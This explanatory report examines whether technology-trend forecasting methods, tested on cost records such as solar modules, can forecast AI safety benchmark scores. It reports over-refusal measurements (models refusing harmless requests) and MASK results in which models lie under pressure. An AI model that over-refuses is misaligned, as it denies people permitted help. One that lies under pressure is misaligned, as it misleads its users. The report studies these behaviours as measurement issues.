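# Forecasting Progress on AI Safety Benchmarks with Technology-Trend Methods

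## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Technology-trend forecasting extrapolates from past measurements of a technology, such as the price of solar panels or the number of transistors on a chip, to estimate future values. Researchers have tested its statistical methods on decades of such data. Benchmark scores provide a comparable record for artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed rule for marking the answers. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do. Safety-relevant benchmarks measure how it behaves, such as whether it resists adversarial attacks, answers honestly and refuses harmful requests. It is an open question whether methods that work on solar panels also work on these behavioural scores, and whether they work as well on them as on capability scores.

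### From test items to a score

A score is usually an average over items, so a model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 80%. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different figure, so the score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula but replaces the number of items with its square root, so that a few very large tests do not dominate its comparison of 60 benchmarks. This more cautious formula gives a standard error of about 7 points. Under either formula, part of the movement in any series of scores is measurement noise, which no method can forecast.

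CyberGym, a public capability benchmark, has 1,507 tasks. In each one, the model receives a real software project and a rough description of a known security flaw, and has to reproduce the flaw. The score is the share of flaws the model reproduces with one attempt at each.

Robustness tests add an adversary. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers on datasets including CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The adversary knows everything about the classifier and may shift each colour value in a picture by at most 8/255 of its full range, so a frog still looks like a frog to people. The classifier gets that picture right only if it answers "frog" under every permitted alteration. Nobody can check every alteration, so researchers run strong attacks and count the pictures it still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound on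 the true robust accuracy. The top model on the leaderboard printed in the paper classified 92% of unaltered pictures correctly and 66.6% under attack. A better attack could lower the second figure without any change to the model.

Scoring honesty requires knowing what the model "believes" as well as what it said. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 items built around checkable propositions, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, and separate neutral prompts elicit its answer three times. A second language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the neutral ones. A model that says 11.4% when asked neutrally but 5% under pressure has lied, whereas one that says 14% in both cases is wrong but honest.

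The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasions and items without a consistent belief do not count as lies, so a model can score well without answering honestly. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on 13.1% of items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%, which gives Llama the higher honesty score. But Llama gave an openly honest answer on only 13.9% of items, against 47.6% for Claude. Anyone forecasting "honesty" therefore has to choose between the honesty score and the share of openly honest answers first.

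### Why refusal needs two numbers

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones that resemble them. For example, they paired "Kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, with "kill a person". They then checked by hand how often models of that year refused outright.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
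|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no guardrail prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% |

Llama 2 has the best score in the first column, but a model that refused everything would beat it. Adding some standing instructions to Mistral raised both of its numbers, as its two rows show. A developer can therefore improve a model's score on harmful requests by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Ratings of how harmful a reply is have the same weakness when a refusal automatically gets the lowest harm rating, so *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) recommends reading such ratings alongside refusal rates.

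A model's rate of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) probably can't be used to infer its rate of compliance with harmful requests, or vice versa. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03 between the two rates. On one of its benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless requests and complied harmfully with 29.71% of toxic ones, while Airavata did badly on both measures, at 40.70% and 11.70%. With only 21 models, the result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41.

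A larger comparison gives a similar result. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers 72 models and reports a rank correlation of −0.10 between over-refusal and the violation rate, the share of test cases in which a model does what the test counts as unsafe. Within single model families, though, the more cautious versions tended to over-refuse more. So a trade-off like the one in the Mistral rows can exist among one developer's models without showing up in a plot of all developers' models.

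### Three series from one set of scores

That difference between one developer and the whole field affects forecasts generally. Suppose two developers, A and B, release a total of five models in a year, and all five are scored on the same test.

| Month | Model | Score | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A1 | 70% | 70% |
| March | B1 | 62% | 70% |
| June | A2 | 78% | 78% |
| September | B2 | 75% | 78% |
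| December | A3 | 74% | 78% |

The record, meaning the best score by any model so far, runs 70, 70, 78, 78, 78. It cannot fall while the test stays the same, and it tends to rise simply because more models enter, since the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Developer A's models score 70, 78, 74. The scores of all models by release date are 70, 62, 78, 75, 74, which mix progress with differences between developers. A forecast fitted to the record would put the next score at 78 or above, which is sensible for the record but a poor guess for A4.

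A developer's new model scores lower than its predecessor often enough to matter, and this happens on capability tests too. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the technical report that accompanied its release), Anthropic reported that the model reproduced 52.7% of the CyberGym flaws, down from 65.2% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

The same card reports the share of harmful requests that got a harmless reply. Whether this share rose or fell between the two models depends on how they were accessed. Through the API, with no system prompt, it fell from 97.71% to 96.65%. On the company's consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it rose from 98.29% to 99.20%.

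With refusal, there may also be no single best model. Among five models that Al Hasan and Biswas tabulate, Qwen-2.5-7B has low rates of both over-refusal (0.80%) and harmful compliance (0.16%), but Falcon-3-7B has lower harmful compliance and DeepSeek-R1-7B has lower over-refusal. None of the three beats another on both rates. The record is therefore a frontier of several models, and a forecaster must either say how much over-refusal a given safety gain is worth or forecast the two rates separately.

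The test may also change between reports. In June, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% for Claude Fable 5 on the consumer site. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reported 99.54% for the same model on the same measure, and attributed such differences to routine updates of the evaluation. That shift is about as large as the change from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Anyone who combines scores from successive reports into one series may therefore be extrapolating a change in the test.

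### Making a forecast and marking it

To test a forecasting method without waiting years, researchers use hindcasts, also called backtests. They make a forecast from data up to some past date and check it against what followed. The later data must not influence the forecast. *Hindcast* (2026) applies this rule strictly to language models that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets, by limiting each model to a frozen archive from before the date of the question. With benchmark trends, the influence can be harder to notice. A forecaster who already knows that scores levelled off in 2025 may choose a curve that levels off, which will then match the 2025 scores very well.

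Suppose a score was 50, 52, 58 and 62 in four successive half-years, and the fifth value is withheld. The changes are 2, 6 and 4 points. Their average, 4, is the drift, and their standard deviation, 2, is the volatility. Adding the drift to the fourth score gives a forecast of 66.

A prediction interval gives a range around that forecast to show its uncertainty. If the changes follow a normal distribution and the true drift and volatility are 4 and 2, an 80% interval extends 1.28 × 2 points either side of the forecast, from 63.4 to 68.6. But both estimates come from only three changes, and the standard correction for so small a sample widens the interval to 61.6–70.4. The interval is wider still for later dates.

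Now uncover the fifth score, 69. The forecast missed by 3 points. Whether that is good depends on the alternative: a forecaster who had simply assumed no change would have said 62 and missed by 7. This sort of yardstick is indispensable. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted newly published benchmark results from written descriptions of the experiments, with an average error of 15.0 points. That sounds hopeless until one learns that guessing the overall average every time gave an error of 25.5. (This was not a trend method, and the errors of trend methods need their own yardsticks.)

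The Winkler score penalizes an interval for being wide and for missing the outcome. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasts, scores 80% intervals by adding the width of the interval to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower is better. The narrow interval missed the outcome and scores 5.1 + 4.4 = 9.5, while the wide one contained it and scores 8.7. If the outcome had been 68, the narrow interval would have scored better, 5.1 against 8.7.

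One outcome is weak evidence of whether the error bars are right. Checking them takes many forecasts and a test of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) illustrate calibration in *Safetywashing* with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, about 80 of every 100 intervals labeled 80% should contain the outcome.

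Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though, since an interval from 0 to 100 never misses, so it should be paired with a measure of error or width. A single score that combines the two can mislead. A popular one is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. *Safetywashing* reports that, across language models on a test of knowledge, the Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a pure measure of calibration error.

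Many forecasts of AI scores include no interval to check. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs prediction intervals for models that nobody has yet run on a benchmark and contrasts this with earlier work that gave only single numbers.

### Why ten points are not always ten points

The worked example used percentage points, which are acceptable in the middle of the scale but cause problems near the ends. A score of 62 that gains 4 points every half-year would pass 100 within five years, which is impossible. Equal gains in points can also be very unequal achievements. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten out of every eleven.

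The logit, ln(p/(1−p)), is a common remedy. It takes the odds of a right answer and stretches them onto a scale without ends.

| Score | Odds of a right answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 89% | 8.1 to 1 | 2.09 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The first gain is 0.41 logits and the second is 2.50, about six times as much. A gain of 0.41 logits from 89% would reach only 92.4%. If drift and volatility are computed on logits and the forecasts are then converted back to percentages, the forecasts always stay between 0% and 100%. They can still overshoot if the practical ceiling is below 100%, for example because the answer key contains errors.

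This matters more for refusal than for most capability tests, because refusal scores at the leading developers are already close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic reports that, without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5 gave harmless replies to 97.09% of harmful requests and its successor, Mythos 5.1, to 94.67%. The drop is only 2.4 points, but the failure rate nearly doubled, from 2.91% to 5.33%, and on the logit scale the drop is about as large as one from 50% to 35%. The stated margins of error, 0.20 and 0.73 points, are too small to explain it. Over-refusal went from 0.03% to 0%, and the logit of zero is undefined. A forecaster would have to add a small constant, and the forecast would then depend on the constant.

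### The question in testable form

Suppose someone forecasts scores on twenty capability benchmarks and twenty safety-relevant ones, using the same method, past starting date and time horizon for all of them. Are the errors on the safety scores larger, on a common scale and relative to a forecast of no change? Does the method consistently predict more safety than is later observed, or less? Do the 80% intervals contain about 80% of the outcomes?

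Error size, bias and interval calibration are separate measures, and a forecasting method can do well on one but badly on another. Errors of +5 and −5 are large but average to zero, whereas repeated errors of +2 are smaller but biased. Wide intervals can accurately reflect the uncertainty of a method that predicts badly. For refusal, each measure needs separate values for harmful and harmless requests.

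Twenty benchmarks would also be a small sample. Even if a forecaster's 80% intervals were perfectly calibrated, they would contain 14 or fewer of the 20 outcomes about one time in five, assuming the misses are independent. The misses won't be independent when one change in training practice moves many scores at once.

There are few direct tests of this kind. Nobody appears to have published a large hindcast of robustness, honesty and refusal scores with intervals, let alone one that also applies the same procedure to capability scores. Most of the evidence is about related questions, such as how well the methods forecast older technologies or whether a safety score rises with general capability. Inferences from that evidence to forecast errors on safety benchmarks could be wrong.

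## Tests on the cost records of past technologies

The longest tests of trend forecasting use data on production costs. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Oxford collected yearly costs for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and calculated how far off a simple extrapolation would have been at each point in the past. They also derived a formula for the error bars, which requires only a short series of past values, so anyone can apply it to benchmark scores. How far to trust it there depends on which kinds of series the tests covered.

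### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters now use the name more loosely, and *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) defines it as an exponential fall in cost with time, so a product gets cheaper by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 from the costs of building airplanes, and later users apply it more broadly than he did. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design, not at new designs.

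Solar modules fit both laws. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate that module prices fell by about 11% a year, or 23% for every doubling of cumulative production. If production itself causes the savings, a government can make solar modules cheaper by subsidizing them, whereas under Moore's law the price falls at the same rate whatever the government does. Lafond and colleagues warn that the correlation between cost and production does not establish the cause.

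Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For each year, they fitted every law to the earlier years only and forecast all the later ones. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came a close second. A law that used only annual output did worse over short horizons, and one that combined annual with cumulative output did worse over long ones. Another law, which combined time with cumulative output, fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on later years that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

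The other five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors. The paper's headline figure, an error that grows by 2.5% a year, is easy to misread because it refers to the square root of the logarithmic error. In terms of cost, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A forecaster therefore gains little from deliberating over which law to use, and the average error for chemicals and transistors may not carry over to a new kind of series.

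Sahal had explained in 1979 why two such different laws could nearly tie. If cost falls and cumulative production grows, each at a steady rate, then time and production are interchangeable as predictors. In the solar data of Lafond and colleagues, the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.38, the same exponent they get by fitting Wright's law directly.

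Cumulative production usually grows steadily, because adding up many years of output smooths out year-to-year changes. When Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 technologies, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly, even though they gave it the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. The two forecasts would diverge if production suddenly sped up or stalled, but Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of that to tell which law would then do better.

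Benchmark scores have dates but no obvious count of units produced, so the time-based law is easier to apply to them. Judging by the cost data, using it loses little accuracy as long as the effort behind the technology grows steadily.

### A random walk in the logarithm of cost

Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to all the past data and extended it to make forecasts, which causes problems when the latest value is far from the line. For example, the cost of solar electricity had risen in the years before 2009, so their forecast from that year begins with a sudden drop back to the trend.

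Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start their forecasts from the latest cost instead. They use a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock. Each shock has a permanent effect, so a shortage that makes a product 10% more expensive this year raises the forecast for all later years by at least 10%. A constant drift in the logarithm corresponds to a constant percentage change in the cost, so a drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by just under 10% a year.

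Each forecast uses the last m + 1 yearly costs, which contain m changes. The method estimates the drift and volatility from them as in the first section's half-yearly example, but with log costs in place of scores. The changes add up to the last log cost minus the first, so only those two years affect the estimated drift. The forecast log cost t years ahead is the latest log cost plus t times that drift.

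The forecast can miss for two reasons, and each adds a term to the expected squared error. First, t more shocks will occur, each with variance K², where K is the true volatility. If the shocks are independent, their sum has variance K²t. This part of the error would remain even if the true drift were known exactly.

Second, the estimated drift is itself off. It is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by t, which multiplies the variance by t² and gives K²t²/m. Past shocks cause the error in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

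expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

In practice the forecaster does not know K either, and has to estimate it from the same few changes. Sometimes those changes happen to be very alike. The estimated volatility is then far too small, and a perfectly ordinary miss looks enormous beside it. For this reason the error, divided by the estimated volatility and by the square root of t + t²/m, follows a Student distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. Its variance is (m − 1)/(m − 3) rather than 1. In units of the estimated volatility, therefore:

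expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The first factor is 2 with five changes and 1.15 with sixteen. With three it is infinite, because near-identical changes are then too common for the average to converge. The method still gives an interval in that case. The worked example with four half-yearly scores used it, with m = 3 and t = 1, to get the 80% range of 61.6–70.4.

For a window of five changes, the formula gives these values:

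| Years ahead | Future shocks, t | Error in the drift, t²/5 | Expected squared error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 14.1 |

The error in a one-year forecast comes almost entirely from that year's shock. At five years, which is also the length of the estimation window, shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally, and beyond that the drift contributes more. A longer record therefore helps mainly at these long horizons. With sixteen changes instead of five, the last figure in the table falls from 14.1 to 7.2.

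### The 6,391 hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database whose compilers had included whatever records they could find. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, 39 of which are chemicals. Many of the chemical records stop in the early 1970s because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

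For each technology, they estimated drift and volatility from five successive changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, or to the end of the record if that came sooner. They then moved the window forward a year and repeated the process, which produced 6,391 forecasts in all. A window of five changes is very short, but it left the most years for checking the forecasts.

That number overstates the amount of evidence, since neighbouring forecasts share most of their data. Under the paper's counting rule, the 79-year record for US milk produces 1,270 of the forecasts, or about a fifth. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough to test a 20-year forecast, and milk accounts for nearly half of the forecasts at that horizon. To address this, Farmer and Lafond checked that giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall result. They also simulated many artificial datasets with the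 same structure as the real one to see how much the results could vary by chance.

The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts. This is the central result, and it is impressive for a model that contains no information about any particular technology. However, the observed squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

To close that gap, Farmer and Lafond allowed for autocorrelation, the tendency of each change to resemble the one before it. In the extended model, each year's change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. A θ of 0.63 fitted the errors and implies a correlation of about 0.45 between successive changes. Good and bad years then come in runs, which move the cost further from the forecast than independent shocks would. For long records and long horizons, this multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or about 1.9.

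With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors agree with the observed ones at all 20 horizons, though only barely for forecasts one year ahead. The errors also depart from the Student distribution by about as much as chance alone would produce. Farmer and Lafond could adjust only θ, and there might easily have been no value that fit.

Still, they chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they measured autocorrelation in the individual cost records, the average was only 0.25, a value their test rejects. Something else must have made the errors larger. The errors shrank as the window grew from 4 changes to 16, roughly as they should if the drift stays constant, which is evidence against a changing drift as the cause.

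Lafond and colleagues say they include the equivalent term in their own model partly to raise the theoretical errors to match the observed ones. They also found that the best value changed with the window and the horizon, which they take as a sign that the model is not quite right. It seems safest to treat 0.63 as a correction estimated from cost data, since benchmark scores may need a different one.

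Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, costs tended to end up somewhat higher than forecast, so progress was slightly slower than the trend implied.

Volatility also rises with the rate of improvement. Milk got cheaper by about 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02, while transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. For DNA sequencing the figures were −0.84 and 0.83. A straight line fitted to all 53 technologies has a slope of 0.76, so on average each extra 0.10 of yearly improvement comes with nearly 0.08 of extra volatility. Fast progress therefore does not imply narrow error bars. Part of this pattern probably comes from the choice of technologies, since a filter for significant improvement removes products that improve slowly and fluctuate a lot. Corn, for example, did not pass the filter. It had a drift of −0.02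 and a volatility of 0.17, about five times the value on the line.

### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar modules, which stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 past changes they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. With θ at 0.63, those figures imply the following prices in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Median forecast | 95% interval |
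|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13–1.27 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05–1.23 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 |

They put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%.

Later work supports the direction of this forecast but doesn't settle how accurate it was. Lafond and colleagues used a 41-year record instead of the earlier 34 years and estimated a faster drift of −0.121. Some of the additional years may lie at the start of the record, so the faster drift doesn't show that prices after 2013 fell faster than forecast. Baumgärtner (2025) reports in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* that the cost of solar electricity has fallen roughly exponentially since 1990, by a factor of about 100, and expects it to fall further. But that cost includes much more than the module, and the other parts have followed different trends.

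A proper check requires module prices in 2013 dollars, and even then it would be an easy test to pass. The interval for 2025 is so wide that the price would land outside it only if it fell by more than about 94% from its 2013 level or rose by more than about 50%. The method gives intervals this wide for a fairly volatile technology twelve years ahead, so one success with solar adds little to the evidence from the hindcasts.

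### Later work

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, where Lafond and his colleagues developed time-series models for "performance curves", records of how a technology's cost or performance changes. The same group has since turned to how technologies spread, and *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts adoption with S-curves, which flatten as they near a limit.

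Trend methods have a good record against expert judgement. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Baumgärtner, citing several comparisons, concludes that statistical models forecast more accurately than expert surveys or models of underlying mechanisms, provided the forecaster has enough historical data and a clear definition of the quantity. Solar costs meet this condition, with decades of data. Many safety benchmarks, however, have existed for only a few years, and definitions of "honesty" or "refusal" can vary widely, as the first section showed.

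Adding more information to a trend does not reliably help, because with short records, extra variables tend to fit chance patterns in past data. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests predictions of whether the best available products will advance on a given capability in a given year. In most of the 19 test years, a model using four predictors from the past record of the leading products did better than one that added twenty indicators about the wider range of products. The larger model was also overconfident when it predicted a high chance of an advance. Predicting whether an advance happens is a different task from predicting its size, but the result resembles how the law combining time with production performed in the test by Nagy and colleagues.

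The Oxford group now plans to apply its approach to AI. INET Oxford's description of the new programme covers how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve, but not robustness, honesty or refusal.

### Thirteen technologies without a clear trend

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they left out 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant downward trend at the 10% level. These include crude oil, motor gasoline, corn, magnesium and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year.

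This is a sensible choice for their purpose, but they applied the filter to each full record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in 1965 could not have known which products would pass. Suppose a product got cheaper for six years and then more expensive for ten. A forecast made in the sixth year would have been badly wrong, but the product would probably have failed the filter, so the forecast would not have been counted. The published errors therefore probably understate the errors someone would make by extrapolating an early trend without knowing whether it will last, though the published results do not show by how much.

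The formula does not require a trend, because a random walk can have zero drift. Farmer and Lafond note that 150 years of coal prices are consistent with such a walk, but they did not test the error bars on series of this kind in their hindcasts.

Extrapolating a weak trend can also make forecasts worse. Under the random-walk model with independent shocks, a forecast of no change has an expected squared error of K²t + μ²t², where the second term comes from ignoring the drift. The trend forecast has an expected squared error of K²t + K²t²/m, where the second term comes from estimating the drift imperfectly. The trend forecast is therefore better only if the size of the true drift exceeds K/√m. This threshold does not depend on the horizon, so a trend too weak to improve a one-year forecast will not improve a ten-year forecast either.

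When the drift is estimated from five changes, it has to be at least 0.45 times the volatility for extrapolation to beat assuming that the price will stay the same. Solar modules meet this condition easily, with a drift of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Corn falls well short, with a drift of 0.02 and a volatility of 0.17. For a series with no drift, extrapolating from five changes doubles the expected squared error five years ahead, compared with assuming no change.

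Before applying the method to a safety benchmark, a forecaster should check whether its scores show a drift distinguishable from noise. The hindcasts on transistors and chemicals are at least relevant to robust accuracy if it has climbed steadily for years. A refusal rate that rises with one model and falls with the next is more like the cost of corn, and the method's good record on the 53 improving technologies is no reason to trust a forecast of it.

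### Units that keep their meaning

A cost series is useful only if the product being priced stays the same. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a good unit because it does the same work today as it did in 1960, whereas television sets have improved so much that the price per set understates the progress. Nagy and colleagues required each technology to keep a "functional unit" throughout its record, though they concede that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early one. Cost per kilowatt-hour can also understate progress, since, as Farmer and Lafond point out, making coal and nuclear power cleaner and safer raised their costs.

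They could not correct for all this, and argue that their results are conservative because the forecasts would probably have been more accurate with better units. That is reasonable for a pool of 53 technologies, where the distortions differ between products and partly cancel out.

A single safety benchmark has no such protection. Robust accuracy depends on how strong the attack is, and researchers keep finding stronger ones. If a classifier resists 60% of attacks one year and its successor resists 60% of better attacks the next, the series is flat even though the classifiers have improved, much as with the television sets. If the attack stays fixed, developers can train against it, and the score may rise faster than resistance to new attacks does. Revisions to the evaluation, like those behind Claude Fable 5's two harmless response rates, also change the unit of measurement. The formula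 would include all these shifts in its estimates of the technology's drift or volatility, and project them forward.

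## S-curves, ceilings and saturated benchmarks

The random walk used for costs has no floor, so its forecasts can keep falling by the same percentage every year. A benchmark score, however, can't exceed 100%. S-curves suit quantities with such a limit because they start slowly, speed up and then level off. Forecasters have used them for about two centuries, mostly to predict how far a population, a disease or a new product will spread.

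### The logistic curve

The best-known S-curve is the logistic:

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the proportional growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the date when the quantity Q reaches half its ceiling. Q's proportional growth rate is k × (1 − Q/L), which falls as Q approaches L.

This expression shows why the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Suppose k is 30% a year and the quantity stands at 5. The current growth rate is 28.5% a year if the ceiling is 100 and 29.3% if it is 200, a difference that any realistic amount of noise would hide. Once the quantity reaches 50, the two rates are 15% and 22.5%, which are much easier to tell apart, but by then a forecast of the ceiling is less useful.

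The problem gets worse if the true curve isn't logistic. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited noiseless data could not distinguish them. A logistic fit to such data would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but it would come from the choice of curve.

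Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to predict that growth will start slowing about now. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of oil, where analysts have predicted an imminent global peak for decades while production kept rising. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times as high.

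### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured this bias by simulation. He generated 10,000 noisy logistic curves with a known ceiling, cut each one off at some stage, and fitted a logistic curve to the 50 observations before the cut. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 0.4 times the true value. The fits also placed the midpoint about three years too early. A typical forecast followed the true curve until about 20% of the ceiling and then fell below it.

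The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. It also appeared with other kinds of noise and with another S-curve, the Gompertz, where it disappeared by about 20%. Estimates of the growth rate were nearly unbiased from the start.

Many combinations of an S-curve's ceiling and midpoint fit early data almost equally well, so small amounts of noise determine which one fits best. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, reports that fitting programs also flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and that noisier data makes this bias worse. It suggests favouring the fit with the highest ceiling.

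Wagenvoort proposes a more systematic correction:

1. Fit the curve as usual, and keep the estimated growth rate and noise level.
2. Simulate many curves with that growth rate and noise but a known ceiling, cut them off at different stages, and fit each one.
3. Find the stage at which the simulated fits place the midpoint about as far away as the real fit does. The real curve is probably at a similar stage.
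4. Divide the real estimate of the ceiling by the average bias at that stage. If the simulated fits recover 40% of the true ceiling on average, divide by 0.4.
5. Estimate the growth rate and midpoint again with the corrected ceiling.

The results for data that stop at 5% of the true ceiling are as follows, with the true ceiling set to 1:

| Method | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
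| Fit suited to the noise | 0.4 | 0.2–0.55 |
| Least squares on the raw data | 0.7 | 0.2–20 |
| Fit suited to the noise, then corrected | about 1 | 0.6–1.25 |

Least squares on the raw data is a standard method, but a quarter of its estimates were more than 20 times too high. Any single forecast from it is therefore close to worthless, even though the method's median looks better than that of the uncorrected fit above it.

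The correction works well here because the simulated data meet its assumptions. When Wagenvoort doubled the noise, the corrected median was still only 30–80% of the true ceiling for data covering 1–5% of the curve. He estimated that the real solar capacity record was noisier still, at about five times the level in the main simulations, and his electric vehicle records had only 15 yearly values. He presents the corrected forecasts for both as illustrations of the method.

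The estimated ceiling isn't always too low, either. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) refits a logistic curve to home solar installations, removing the most recent months one by one. As expected, the estimates stabilized only after installations had peaked, but the bias ran in a different direction from that in an earlier study. The paper suggests that the different curve or fitting method may be responsible.

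### Hindcasts on 120 technologies

Wagenvoort and colleagues tested S-curves on the adoption records of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They started from 1,362 records and kept only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, which let them check early forecasts against nearly the whole curve.

They used the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which replaces the logistic curve's proportional growth rate with k × (1 − (Q/L)^β). Setting β to 1 gives the logistic curve. They chose 2/3, which makes the curve asymmetric, so growth slows earlier and the curve takes longer to approach the ceiling. At half the ceiling, the proportional growth rate is 37% of its initial value, compared with 50% for a logistic curve. The curve is steepest at about 46% of the ceiling.

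A single S-shaped curve explains 93% of the variance once each record is rescaled by its own ceiling, speed and timing. But the researchers estimated those three quantities with hindsight, so the fit is little evidence of how well the curve would forecast.

Wagenvoort, whose thesis includes the study, describes hindcasts made from the points at which a technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its eventual level. Each hindcast required at least five earlier data points, which left 68 technologies at the 5% stage and all 120 at the 50% stage. The Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values for the ceiling and the other parameters, then narrows that range as data come in. When the researchers replaced the starting range with a nearly uninformative one, the point forecasts got worse.

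Point forecasts made from the 5% stage had a median error within a factor of two, in some cases up to a century ahead, though forecasts for a large minority of technologies could have been further off. The asymmetric curve had smaller median errors than the logistic at every horizon. The Gompertz curve did slightly better at short horizons, but its forecasts were systematically too low.

The stated probabilities were less accurate, and outcomes landed above the predicted range too often. The researchers compared the stated probability that an outcome would fall below a given level with how often that happened. For forecasts from the 5% stage, the largest gap was 30 percentage points. Widening the forecasts, mostly upward, by an amount fitted to the same hindcasts reduced this gap to 14 points. It stayed at about 14 when the researchers left out each technology in turn and refitted the widening,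 so no single technology explains the improvement. A 14-point gap is still large enough to matter to anyone relying on the intervals.

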